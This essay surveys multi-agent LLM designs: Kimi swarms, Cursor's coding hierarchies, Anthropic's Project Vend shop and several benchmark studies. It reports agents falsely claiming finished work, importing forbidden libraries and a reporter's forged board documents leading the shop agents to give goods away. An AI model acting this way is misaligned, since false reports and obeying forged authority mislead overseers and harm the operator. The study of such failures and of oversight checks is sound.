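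An experiment could separate the effect of PARL from the effects of the tools and prompt by giving a version of K2.5 without PARL the same tools and a carefully written prompt, then rewording the prompt for both versions. The Kimi Team compare the swarm only with single agents. The puppeteer's scores before and after training are closer to this experiment because the pool of agents stays the same, but the baseline is an untrained selector rather than a well-prompted orchestrator.

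### Unfamiliar tasks and other subagents

A habit learned in training may fail under conditions that differ from training. Moonshot's in-house test covers open web search, batch downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words. The first three closely resemble the training tasks. Long-form writing seems less similar, so its score would be some evidence of transfer, but Moonshot publishes only the total for all four. The puppeteer learns online, as it works through tasks, so its later scores don't measure transfer to new kinds of work.

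An orchestrator trained with one set of subagents may also work poorly with another. The puppeteer learned to stop early when its agents were large models. With small models, it kept its runs about as long and saved tokens by choosing agents that used fewer of them. If the policy trained on large models were used with small ones without further training, it might stop before the weaker agents had finished.

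Moonshot has since built a system that would allow such a test. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, raises the limit to 300 subagents, according to Moonshot AI's product page, *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, which repeats the claim of a speed-up of about 4.5 times. On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 86.3 against 83.2 for a single agent with context management, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*. This 3.1-point lead is about the same as K2.5's.

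K2.6 also has a preview feature, Claw Groups, in which it coordinates people and agents that run on any model. Moonshot AI claims the coordinator matches tasks to each agent's skills and reassigns them when an agent fails or stalls, but gives no measurements of how well this works with other developers' models. An agent that competently finishes the wrong task is also harder to detect than one that stalls.

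*AOrchestra* (2026) also has a trainable orchestrator, which creates subagents as it goes and can improve how it divides tasks, passes on context and allocates capabilities. *E³-Orch* (2026) again freezes the agents that carry out the work. Its training branches a run at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the alternatives, rewarding performance, low cost and complete plans. This credits individual decisions more precisely than one score for the whole run would.

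*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), from October, trains an orchestrator that gives each new subagent a goal, selected context, tools and a budget. The training combines the reward for the final answer with feedback from the subagents, which can help the orchestrator improve individual assignments.

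## Managers and workers on the same model: Cursor's coding agents and Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's Research system and Kimi's swarm each put one orchestrator above a single layer of workers. Some developers have added more ranks, such as planners that appoint other planners, or a manager that only supervises another agent. A manager can correct a subordinate only if it notices what the subordinate missed, which is less likely when both run on the same weights. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has described a hierarchy of coding agents, and Anthropic has described putting a chief executive agent over an agent running a small shop.

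### Why agents of equal rank got stuck

Cursor engineer Wilson Lin wanted to see how far current models could get with a very large task, building a web browser. He asked one instance of Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and repeatedly told it to continue. It lost track of its work and reported success far too early, as Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*. He then tried many agents at once.

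Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes his first design of this kind, in which all the agents had the same rank. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before writing to it and release it afterwards, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task at once.

Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and others wrote to the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. More prompting did not help.

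Lin next replaced the lock with a rule that let any agent read the file at any time but rejected a write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser. None took responsibility for a whole feature, so they kept changing the code for long periods without making progress.

Better software can fix a faulty lock. The agents' neglect of hard tasks is more relevant to shared goals. They were all working on the same project, and each small change was a reasonable contribution to it, but sharing a project didn't lead them to divide the work in a way that would finish it.

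### Planners, workers and a judge

Lin then separated the roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker took a task, completed it and submitted its changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

This solved most of the coordination problems, but each cycle lasted until its slowest worker finished. An agent that started in the wrong direction might not change course until the next cycle. Lin therefore gave planning and supervision to one continuously running agent. He also removed the judge, because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

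The combined agent failed in new ways. It paused at random, stopped launching workers, wrote code itself and claimed to have finished when it hadn't. Lin thinks it had too many jobs and lists nine, from research to merging other agents' changes.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker edits its own copy of the code, has no information about the larger system, and finishes by sending a report to the planner that requested the task. The report covers completed work, concerns and departures from the assignment, so it can alert the planner to mistakes the worker detects.

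Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that checked changes for quality and resolved conflicts between them. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers were waiting for it, so he removed it. By then he had dropped both roles that checked other agents' work, and the remaining managers mainly decided what to build.

Lin notes that the result resembles some human software teams and suggests that this is emergent behaviour, since nobody explicitly trained the models to work that way. However, he wrote the roles into the harness himself after several failures, whereas nobody assigned the roles in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

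### What the hierarchy built

The browser agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At their peak they made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. Lin said about 2,000 agents ran at once, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison's (2026) summary of an interview with him. Lin could stop a run but not steer it. In another experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed early automatic checks but still needed careful review.

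The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly and without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. An agent had switched JavaScript off while other agents were still building the engine to run it.

Lin wanted the agents to build the browser from scratch, but they imported outside libraries, including one that calculates page layouts. One agent brought in a ready-made JavaScript engine because it didn't want to wait for other agents to finish writing the project's own. As Lin remembers it, the agent meant the import to be temporary. The import helped the agent with its own task but went against the purpose of the project. Lin blamed his instructions, which had never specified what the agents had to write themselves. The problem was corrected in a later run by a person's prompt, not by a planner, with an explicit list of forbidden libraries.

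When Lin required every commit to be completely correct, one small error could halt the system, because many agents left their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. He decided to accept a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a final clean-up before release.

### One model in two harnesses

In July 2026 Cursor tested an old and a new version of the swarm on the same job, rebuilding the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents had no access to the internet or SQLite's source code. He graded the results with a test suite of millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about.

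For the browser, Cursor eventually chose different models for different roles. Two of the four SQLite configurations used one model throughout, either GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5, so they are better examples of managers and workers with the same weights. The Grok 4.5 runs differed greatly between the two harnesses.

| Grok 4.5 as planner and worker | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
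| Conflicts between changes to the same code | over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |
| Queries answered correctly after four hours | run already paused | 80 per cent |

Both versions had planners above workers. In the old one, each planner had authority over its own branch, but nothing ensured that the branches fitted together. Planners in different branches built the same component without knowing about each other, and the code ended up with three packages for SQL, the database's query language.

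Cursor changed the planners' prompts so that no two branches would decide the same question. A harder problem arose when two planners knew about each other and kept undoing each other's changes. Cursor made agents record design decisions in shared documents and link dependent code to those documents. The compiler checks these links. If two documents contradict each other, a reconciling agent merges them, and the resolution reaches the affected code through the links.

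A neutral agent now also resolves conflicts between changes to the same file. In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle such conflicts themselves, but by July he had found that they usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own.

Across the four configurations, the new harness scored between 73 and 85 per cent after four hours, and the old one between 11 and 77. Every configuration later reached 100 per cent in the new harness. Cursor changed the prompts, the review system and the software that stores the code together, so we can't tell from the scores which change helped most. But the results suggest that the same model can coordinate much better in a different harness.

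### How much the prompts decide

Lin concluded in January that "the harness and models matter, but the prompts matter more." For example, planners told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while planners told to "generate 20-100 tasks" took on a much wider scope. Agents told to implement web standards went deep into rarely used features because the instruction didn't rank the features by importance. The agents also neglected speed until Cursor added explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

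Sensitivity to wording varies by model. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol for the SQLite test, but that model reacted more strongly than the others to literal and emphasized wording and went into runaway spirals. Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead, because tuning the prompts for one model alone would have made the comparison unfair.

Lin made these observations during development and doesn't measure the effect of prompts separately from that of the harness. The locks were a clear exception, since no amount of prompting fixed them.

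### A compiler built without an orchestrator

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes a project in which 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 shared a codebase without an orchestrator. Each instance chose its own next task and claimed it by creating a small text file named after the task. If two instances claimed the same one, Git, the program that stored the shared code, forced the second to choose another. This worked better than Cursor's locks, perhaps because each lock covered one task and not a file that every agent needed. Failing tests gave the instances separate problems to work on until they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. That was one huge task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a test that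 compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler, so that each instance could look for faults in different files. After nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000, the team had a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, although it still relied on GCC for one part of the startup code on ordinary PCs. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add automatic checks to block commits that did so.

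### A chief executive for a vending machine

Tests are harder to write for a shop, where many decisions involve people who want a better price. In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money. For the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs moved Claudius to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it a manager, a CEO called Seymour Cash.

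Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a shared channel. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, prohibited profit margins below 50 per cent and required its own approval for all financial decisions. It gave current revenue as $2,649.20 and the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which add up to $14,936.45 rather than $15,000.

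After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But while Cash denied over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that Cash was a poor manager, since many of the requests may have been reasonable. Having to ask may also have deterred Claudius from offering some discounts. The refunds and credits are stronger evidence against Cash. Someone who assumed the pair was maximizing profit would have predicted the fall in discounts, but not the new generosity with refunds and credits. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun making money despite its CEO.

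The two agents also strayed from business, and staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash celebrated going from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" in under 13 hours, and Claudius replied with even more elaborate praise. Anthropic eventually stopped these conversations with more forceful prompts.

Anthropic had more success with a prompt that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices tended to rise and waits grew longer, but both were more realistic. Claudius could also now see what the shop had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise and made a profit on many of the products. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation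 between Clothius's role and Claudius's.

The models, tools and prompts all changed during the second phase, and employees gradually tired of pressing for discounts, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these changes. Andon Labs still uses hierarchies in its later businesses. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive over subagents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Those subagents have separate jobs, as Clothius did, whereas Cash mostly reviewed decisions that Claudius was already making.

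### Why the manager corrected so little

According to Anthropic, Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. For example, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash had authority over Claudius, but neither agent saw a problem, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

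A simple calculation shows how much shared weaknesses matter. Suppose a persuasive customer can talk Claudius into a bad deal with probability p, and can do the same to Cash with the same probability. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept the deal is

P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.3. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and Claudius and the manager both accept 9 per cent of such deals, so the manager stops 70 per cent of those that Claudius would have made. If ρ is 0.8, both accept 25.8 per cent, and the manager stops only 14 per cent. If ρ is 1, the manager stops none. These figures are only illustrative, but correlated errors weaken a majority vote in the same way.

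A manager with the same weights can still make different errors if it has different information. Cash often depended on Claudius for information, which became a problem when *The Wall Street Journal* tried the shop in its newsroom in late 2025. At first Cash ended a free promotion, and Claudius went back to refusing price cuts. A reporter then showed Claudius forged board documents that suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, which accepted the news after the two discussed it. Everything became free again, according to Joanna Stern's article for the *Journal*, which To Vima reprinted. Cash had the authority to reject the change, but Stern mentions no independent check on whether the board had met.

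Shared weights may not be the main cause. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals at the newspaper because its context had filled up. Anthropic also suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. A manager from another developer might have the same tendency, since other companies also train their models to help users. Anthropic doesn't report a trial with a different model as CEO, which would help separate these explanations.

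Cursor's experience with reviewers offers some support for varying both what agents see and which models they run on. Some reviewing agents saw a worker's entire transcript, others only its output, and others only the codebase. Cursor also tried running reviewers on different models. No arrangement caught every error, but Lin found that reviewers with different views were more reliable together. He suspects that they contributed a great deal to the quality of the SQLite runs, though he doesn't give separate results for them.

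### Checks outside the model

A manager that shares its subordinate's weaknesses can still be useful if it gets the missing information from outside both of them. A failed test or a compiler error gives a planner evidence that doesn't depend on the worker's report and that persuasion can't change. This may be partly why hierarchies worked better for Cursor than for the shop, although the tasks also differed in many other ways.

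Business rules can work similarly if the harness enforces them. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it needed a human to make purchases. The rule about checking prices and delivery times was weaker because it was only an instruction in a prompt, and a customer might have talked Claudius out of following it. A program that rejected any sale price below an item's recorded cost would have blocked the free goods at the *Journal*, regardless of the forged documents. A fixed weekly budget would likewise have limited the refunds and credits Cash gave, without relying on its judgement.

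Such checks cover only what somebody thought to include. A minimum price would not have stopped the onion contract. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. People also still have to settle conflicts between aims. To set a refund budget, for example, someone has to decide how much profit the shop should give up to keep its customers happy.

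## Five ways of organizing agents, compared on equal budgets

Neither Cursor's results nor the shop's isolate what the hierarchy itself contributed. To measure that, an experimenter has to give the same tasks and tools to groups of agents that differ only in who sends messages to whom, and to a single agent with the same amount of computation. Yubin Kim, Xin Liu and other researchers at Google and in academia ran the largest study of this kind. Kim and Liu (2026) announced an early version in January in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. The team has since expanded the study from 180 to 260 configurations and from four to six benchmarks, and the results below come from the larger version.

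A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark (a set of test tasks). The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The benchmarks test repairing real programs (SWE-bench Verified), working at a command line (Terminal-Bench), answering the kind of questions a junior financial analyst would get (Finance-Agent), searching many websites (BrowseComp-Plus), doing office tasks such as email and calendars (WorkBench), and crafting objects in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft).

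### Who sends what to whom

A *single agent* does all the work in one context. In the *independent* arrangement, three agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and an aggregator joins their outputs at the end without comparing them or taking a vote. In the *centralized* arrangement, an orchestrator sends assignments to three subagents and reads their reports, for up to five rounds. The subagents don't message each other. In the *decentralized* arrangement, there is no orchestrator, and three agents share their reasoning with one another over three rounds of debate and settle on a common answer. The *hybrid* arrangement has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents exchange some messages directly.

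| Arrangement | Average turns per task | Extra turns over a single agent | Average success | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | none | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim's team calls the extra turns *coordination overhead*. For centralized groups it is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 2.85, or 285 per cent. The number of turns also grows faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the averages predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

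To keep computation equal, Kim's team matched the maximum number of iterations and the total number of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per attempt. A single agent could therefore use about 667 tokens on each of its 7.2 turns, and a centralized group about 173 on each of its 27.7. Because the total is fixed, exchanging messages leaves a group fewer tokens for reasoning on each turn.

The budgets may not have been equal. In the published settings, a single agent can take at most 10 steps, whereas three subagents with three steps each per round can take 45 over five rounds. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also note that the study describes no token ceiling enforced during each attempt. If the groups got more computation, the comparison was biased in their favor.

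Other researchers have looked for the point at which the overhead of coordination outweighs its benefit. In application development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent is lowest with around eight agents. For business workflows such as compliance review, *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* gives a limit of about 15 per cent of the token budget, beyond which coordination overhead reduces the benefit of hierarchical planning. Neither figure is likely to hold for every kind of task.

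### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

On Finance-Agent, centralized groups succeeded on 63.1 per cent of the questions, against 34.9 per cent for single agents. This relative gain of 80.8 per cent is the largest in the study. Decentralized and hybrid groups gained over 70 per cent, and even independent agents gained 57 per cent. A question about a merger is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent worked through such sources one after another and covered too few of them.

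On PlanCraft, every kind of group did worse than a single agent. The relative drop in success rate ranged from 39.1 per cent for hybrid groups to 70.0 per cent for independent groups, which succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time, against 56.8 per cent for single agents. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts it. A centralized group had one agent research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

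Kim's team rates the two benchmarks as almost equally complex, at 0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmarks differ in how much each step depends on the one before.

Effects on the other benchmarks were mostly smaller. Decentralized groups gained 9.2 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.6 per cent on WorkBench. All four kinds of group lost between 2.1 and 14.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and centralized groups lost 19.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench. The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent.

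### What 17.2 times means

Kim's team defines error amplification in two ways. For whole tasks, it is a ratio of failure rates:

A_task = E_group / E_single

E is the share of tasks the system fails to solve. If a single agent fails 50 tasks out of 100 and a group fails 60, the ratio is 1.2. For centralized groups, the ratio was 1.66 on PlanCraft (71.8 / 43.2) and 0.57 on Finance-Agent (36.9 / 65.1).

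The widely quoted values, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized ones, are based on the other definition. Kim's team analysed the tokens in the records of each run to estimate how much extra work results when coordination fails and errors spread. If errors wasted 100 tokens for a single agent, they would waste 1,720 for independent agents and 440 for a centralized group. These factors can't be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already fail just over half of their tasks and no group could fail even twice as often.

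Kim and Liu attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which they call a "validation bottleneck". Every report must pass through it before affecting the answer, so it can catch a figure that contradicts another report. Nobody checks the outputs of independent agents before the aggregator joins them. Other measurements fit this explanation. Factual errors fell by 22.7 per cent on average in the groups whose agents could check each other's work, and by 31.4 per cent on Finance-Agent, where the answers are often numbers that are easy to compare. Among independent agents, errors rose by 4.6 per cent.

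However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking. A centralized group also divides the work differently, and Kim's team did not test an orchestrator that assigns tasks but accepts every report. Voting might have removed some of the independent agents' errors without any communication, but the team didn't test that either. The definition also fits these agents poorly, because agents that exchange no messages have no coordination failures in the study's own classification. Once the team controlled for the other measures of coordination, error amplification no longer helped to predict success (p = 0.658).

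### The 45 per cent rule

Kim's team fitted a regression to its results, a formula that predicts a system's success rate from the model's general capability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Adding agents has a small positive effect (coefficient 0.040), which shrinks as the single agent's score rises (coefficient −0.236). The two cancel when that score is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 in the formula's standardized units, or a success rate of about 45 per cent. The formula predicts that adding agents helps below that rate and hurts above it.

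For instance, GPT-5 nano solved 5 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks alone and 35 per cent in a centralized group, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75 to 70. The rule predicted the right direction for 15 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs on the two software benchmarks, but that check counts only the best of the four groups. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 mini fell from 30 per cent alone to 15 in a centralized group, yet the prediction still counts as correct because independent agents reached 45. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, with a margin of about 20 points either way.

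The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than it looks from a single number. Results on the same benchmark resemble each other, and when Kim's team allowed for this, the −0.236 coefficient was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The team still calls the decline its most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score on its own stays significant. But that coefficient is positive, so it shows only that systems of all kinds do better where a single agent does well.

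Kim's team also reports that coordination carries a larger penalty on tasks with many tools. The coefficient behind this claim, −0.096, is for the product of the number of tools and *efficiency*, which is success divided by relative turn count. It too loses significance under the stricter test (p = 0.205). Its sign is also puzzling. Single agents are the most efficient arrangement, so a negative coefficient lowers their predicted score relative to that of groups on tasks with many tools. On WorkBench, which has the most tools (16), centralized groups lost only 1.2 per cent. A larger penalty on such tasks is plausible, but this study gives weak evidence for it.

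On configurations left out of the fitting, the formula explains about 37 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with only capability, tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Yet the full formula picks the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, against 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a formula based on capability alone. Both results can hold because picking the best arrangement requires only the right order. If a formula predicts scores of 40 and 50 per cent for two arrangements that actually score 60 and 70, it still picks the better one. But the held-out configurations come from the same six benchmarks, so the 87 per cent is weak evidence of how well the formula would work on unfamiliar kinds of task.

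### Newer models

Kim's team then tested the formula, on BrowseComp-Plus only, with three models it had not used for fitting, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. All three score higher on general capability than any model in the original set. The predictions were off by an average of 6.1 percentage points for groups and 13.8 for single agents.

Five findings were each checked on three models. Of the 15 checks, 11 held and two held partly. On all three models, a higher single-agent score went with a smaller gain from adding agents, and either the centralized or the decentralized arrangement did best. Independent agents did worse than a single agent on GPT-5.2, which matched the earlier finding, but on Gemini 3.0 Pro they scored 40 per cent and the single agent scored 36.

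The formula wrongly predicted that hybrid groups would do best with every model, at 56 per cent. They scored between 39 and 44 per cent, while the best group for each model scored 48 or 50. The general pattern carried over to newer models better than the formula did.

### One goal for every agent

All the agents in a group worked on the same task, and the score depended only on whether the group solved it. The study therefore measures how much dividing work hurts performance and how much checking it helps. When agents disagreed, they disagreed about what was true. Contradictory statements made up 8.1 per cent of the text in failed runs and 2.3 per cent in successful ones.

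No agent was told to put speed first while another was told to put exactness first. Low error amplification shows that an orchestrator may catch a wrong figure, but not that it could reconcile conflicting aims like these.

In a smaller experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim's team paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and swapped their roles. In all three pairs, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than the reverse, by 2 to 5 points. These differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, but they don't support the idea that a group succeeds because its orchestrator is capable.

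### Stricter budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that on an equal budget a single agent should usually win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a group pass on. The group derives M from C, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

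Mutual information, written I, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary of a page on Spanish taxes can omit the tax rate but can't supply a rate that the page lacked. The argument holds only if one agent can see all the material and use it perfectly. That condition isn't met when the sources for a research task don't fit in a single context, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the 90.2 per cent gain that Anthropic reported for its Research system.

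Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several linked facts, with models from three families and five group designs. They gave each group the same limit on total thinking tokens as a single agent. The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the best group design averaged 38.8. At 10,000, the gap was only 0.3 points.

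They then damaged the text the agents received. With 30 per cent of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single agent still did better than a group that worked through the question in steps. With 70 per cent replaced, the group did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the group ahead. Dividing the work may therefore help when one agent can no longer tell good information from bad, and not merely when there is more to read.

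Yang and Shi tested the 45 per cent rule in customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records under a written policy. Their group had an orchestrator, an agent with sole access to the database, and a policy adviser, all running on the same model. They shared one allowance of output tokens. To leave room for the group's overhead, it was set at four times a fairly high estimate of the single agent's use. The group still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service area that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 points over the 12 combinations in the main analysis.

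The group scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent in the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45 per cent, although the rule predicts a gain there. Without a token limit, the group at best matched the single agent's score, with 5.5 times its median token use. The group also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, and preventing those was the main reason to expect an adviser to help.

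Yang and Shi disclose that the group had a serious flaw. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders exactly as written. A repair raised this share to 72 per cent in a small trial, but they did not repeat the main experiment. Their result is stronger evidence against one centralized design with a poorly informed orchestrator than against groups in general.

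Their criticism of the method applies more widely. A group's gain is its score minus the single agent's score, which is the baseline. If luck raises the baseline by 5 points, the apparent gain falls by 5. Gains will therefore seem to shrink as baselines rise, even if capability makes no difference. The check on 16 pairs is vulnerable to this effect because it used so few tasks. Yang and Shi simulated such checks with no true dependence on capability. The checks came out right 60 per cent of the time on average, but reached 15 of 16 in only 1 per cent of the simulations, so luck of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

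Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies, including the one by Kim's team, which he classes as matched on iterations only. In that study's 18 comparisons of centralized groups with single agents on the software benchmarks, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average but were ahead in five. These comparisons exclude the large gain on Finance-Agent. Across the nine studies, groups also averaged 4.2 points lower in comparisons where the baseline drew several samples or had a matched resource. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the average doesn't show how often groups help in general.

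He identifies three conditions under which communication could help: the agents hold different evidence, an outside check separates good changes from bad ones, or different models make different mistakes. One experiment tested the first condition. Five instances of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, each saw part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates and exchanged messages for three rounds. They chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. One instance with all the evidence got 92.5 per cent right and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The five instances had the same goal and could pool what they knew, but in only 6 per cent of cases did every instance mention all the evidence that it alone held.

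Some newer designs beat their baselines at similar cost. In *AgentRadio* (2026), four coordinated agents running Claude Opus 4.6 solved 62.1 per cent of a set of long tasks at $19.45 per task. Six independent runs cost $17.76, and the best of them reached 37.9 per cent. Dividing the work alone did no better than the independent runs, so most of the gain seems to come from how the agents kept track of each other.

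*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that read each other's messages through a shared workspace. On BrowseComp-Plus, eight of these agents scored 60.0 per cent using about 20 million tokens per question, while 16 agents in a rival system scored 26.0 per cent using a similar number. The messages can't account for all of that advantage, because the system already had part of it when it ran with one agent and a private workspace.

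## A million steps decided by vote: the MAKER experiment

There is an old mathematical reason to expect that a vote could have removed some of the errors that the independent agents made in the study by Kim's team. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct. If the voters decide independently and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent. This is the *Condorcet jury theorem*. Five voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority if at least three of them are right:

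10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837

If p is below one half, the theorem runs the other way, and the best group is a single voter.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, used voting to get a small language model through more than a million consecutive decisions without a mistake. Their system, MAKER, depends on copies of the model rarely making the same error at the same step. On many other tasks, copies make the same errors much more often.

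### How often copies make the same mistake

Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two voters. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average vote by 1 + (n − 1)r, so n votes carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.2, 100 votes are worth 100 / 20.8, or about 5, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/r, which is also 5.

This formula describes the precision of an average. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that a majority vote can do better than the formula suggests. Suppose that, with probability 0.2, all 101 voters copy one answer, and that otherwise they decide independently, which makes r equal to 0.2. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.94, because a majority of 101 independent voters is almost never wrong. Five independent voters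 would reach only 0.84. The effect of correlation on a vote therefore depends on what causes the correlation.

The correlation between copies of one model comes mostly from the questions. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed up to 10,000 recorded answers per question from two Llama 3 models on mathematics problems. They found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61, which arise because some questions are harder than others. In records from a smaller Llama model, they estimated that the correlation within a single question was about 0.0007. Copies therefore behave much like independent voters on any one question, but on a hard question each is likely to be wrong.

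Suppose a model is right 85 per cent of the time on four fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions, and 10 per cent of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is 70 per cent, and r is 0.43. By Condorcet's theorem, a large group of independent voters with that average would almost certainly be right. But unlimited votes from this model raise accuracy only to 80 per cent, because the majority gets every hard question wrong, while a single copy would get about a tenth of them right.

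When a question has more than two possible answers, the most common answer can be right even if most copies are wrong, as long as the wrong answers are spread among several alternatives. Bay and Yearick also examined 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems. The correct answer appeared at least once for 88 per cent of the problems and was the most common answer for 45 per cent, but it had an outright majority for only 20 per cent. The vote improved little after about 64 answers.

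Voting is still useful in such conditions. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) split 128 answers from a small model into 16 groups of eight and treated each group as one voter. The most common choice was right on 40.7 per cent of over 12,000 questions, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best single voter. At least one voter was right on 44.7 per cent, so the vote achieved more than half of the possible gain over the best single voter. On one philosophy question, though, the wrong answer won by 10 votes to 6.

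Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families was worth about two independent votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

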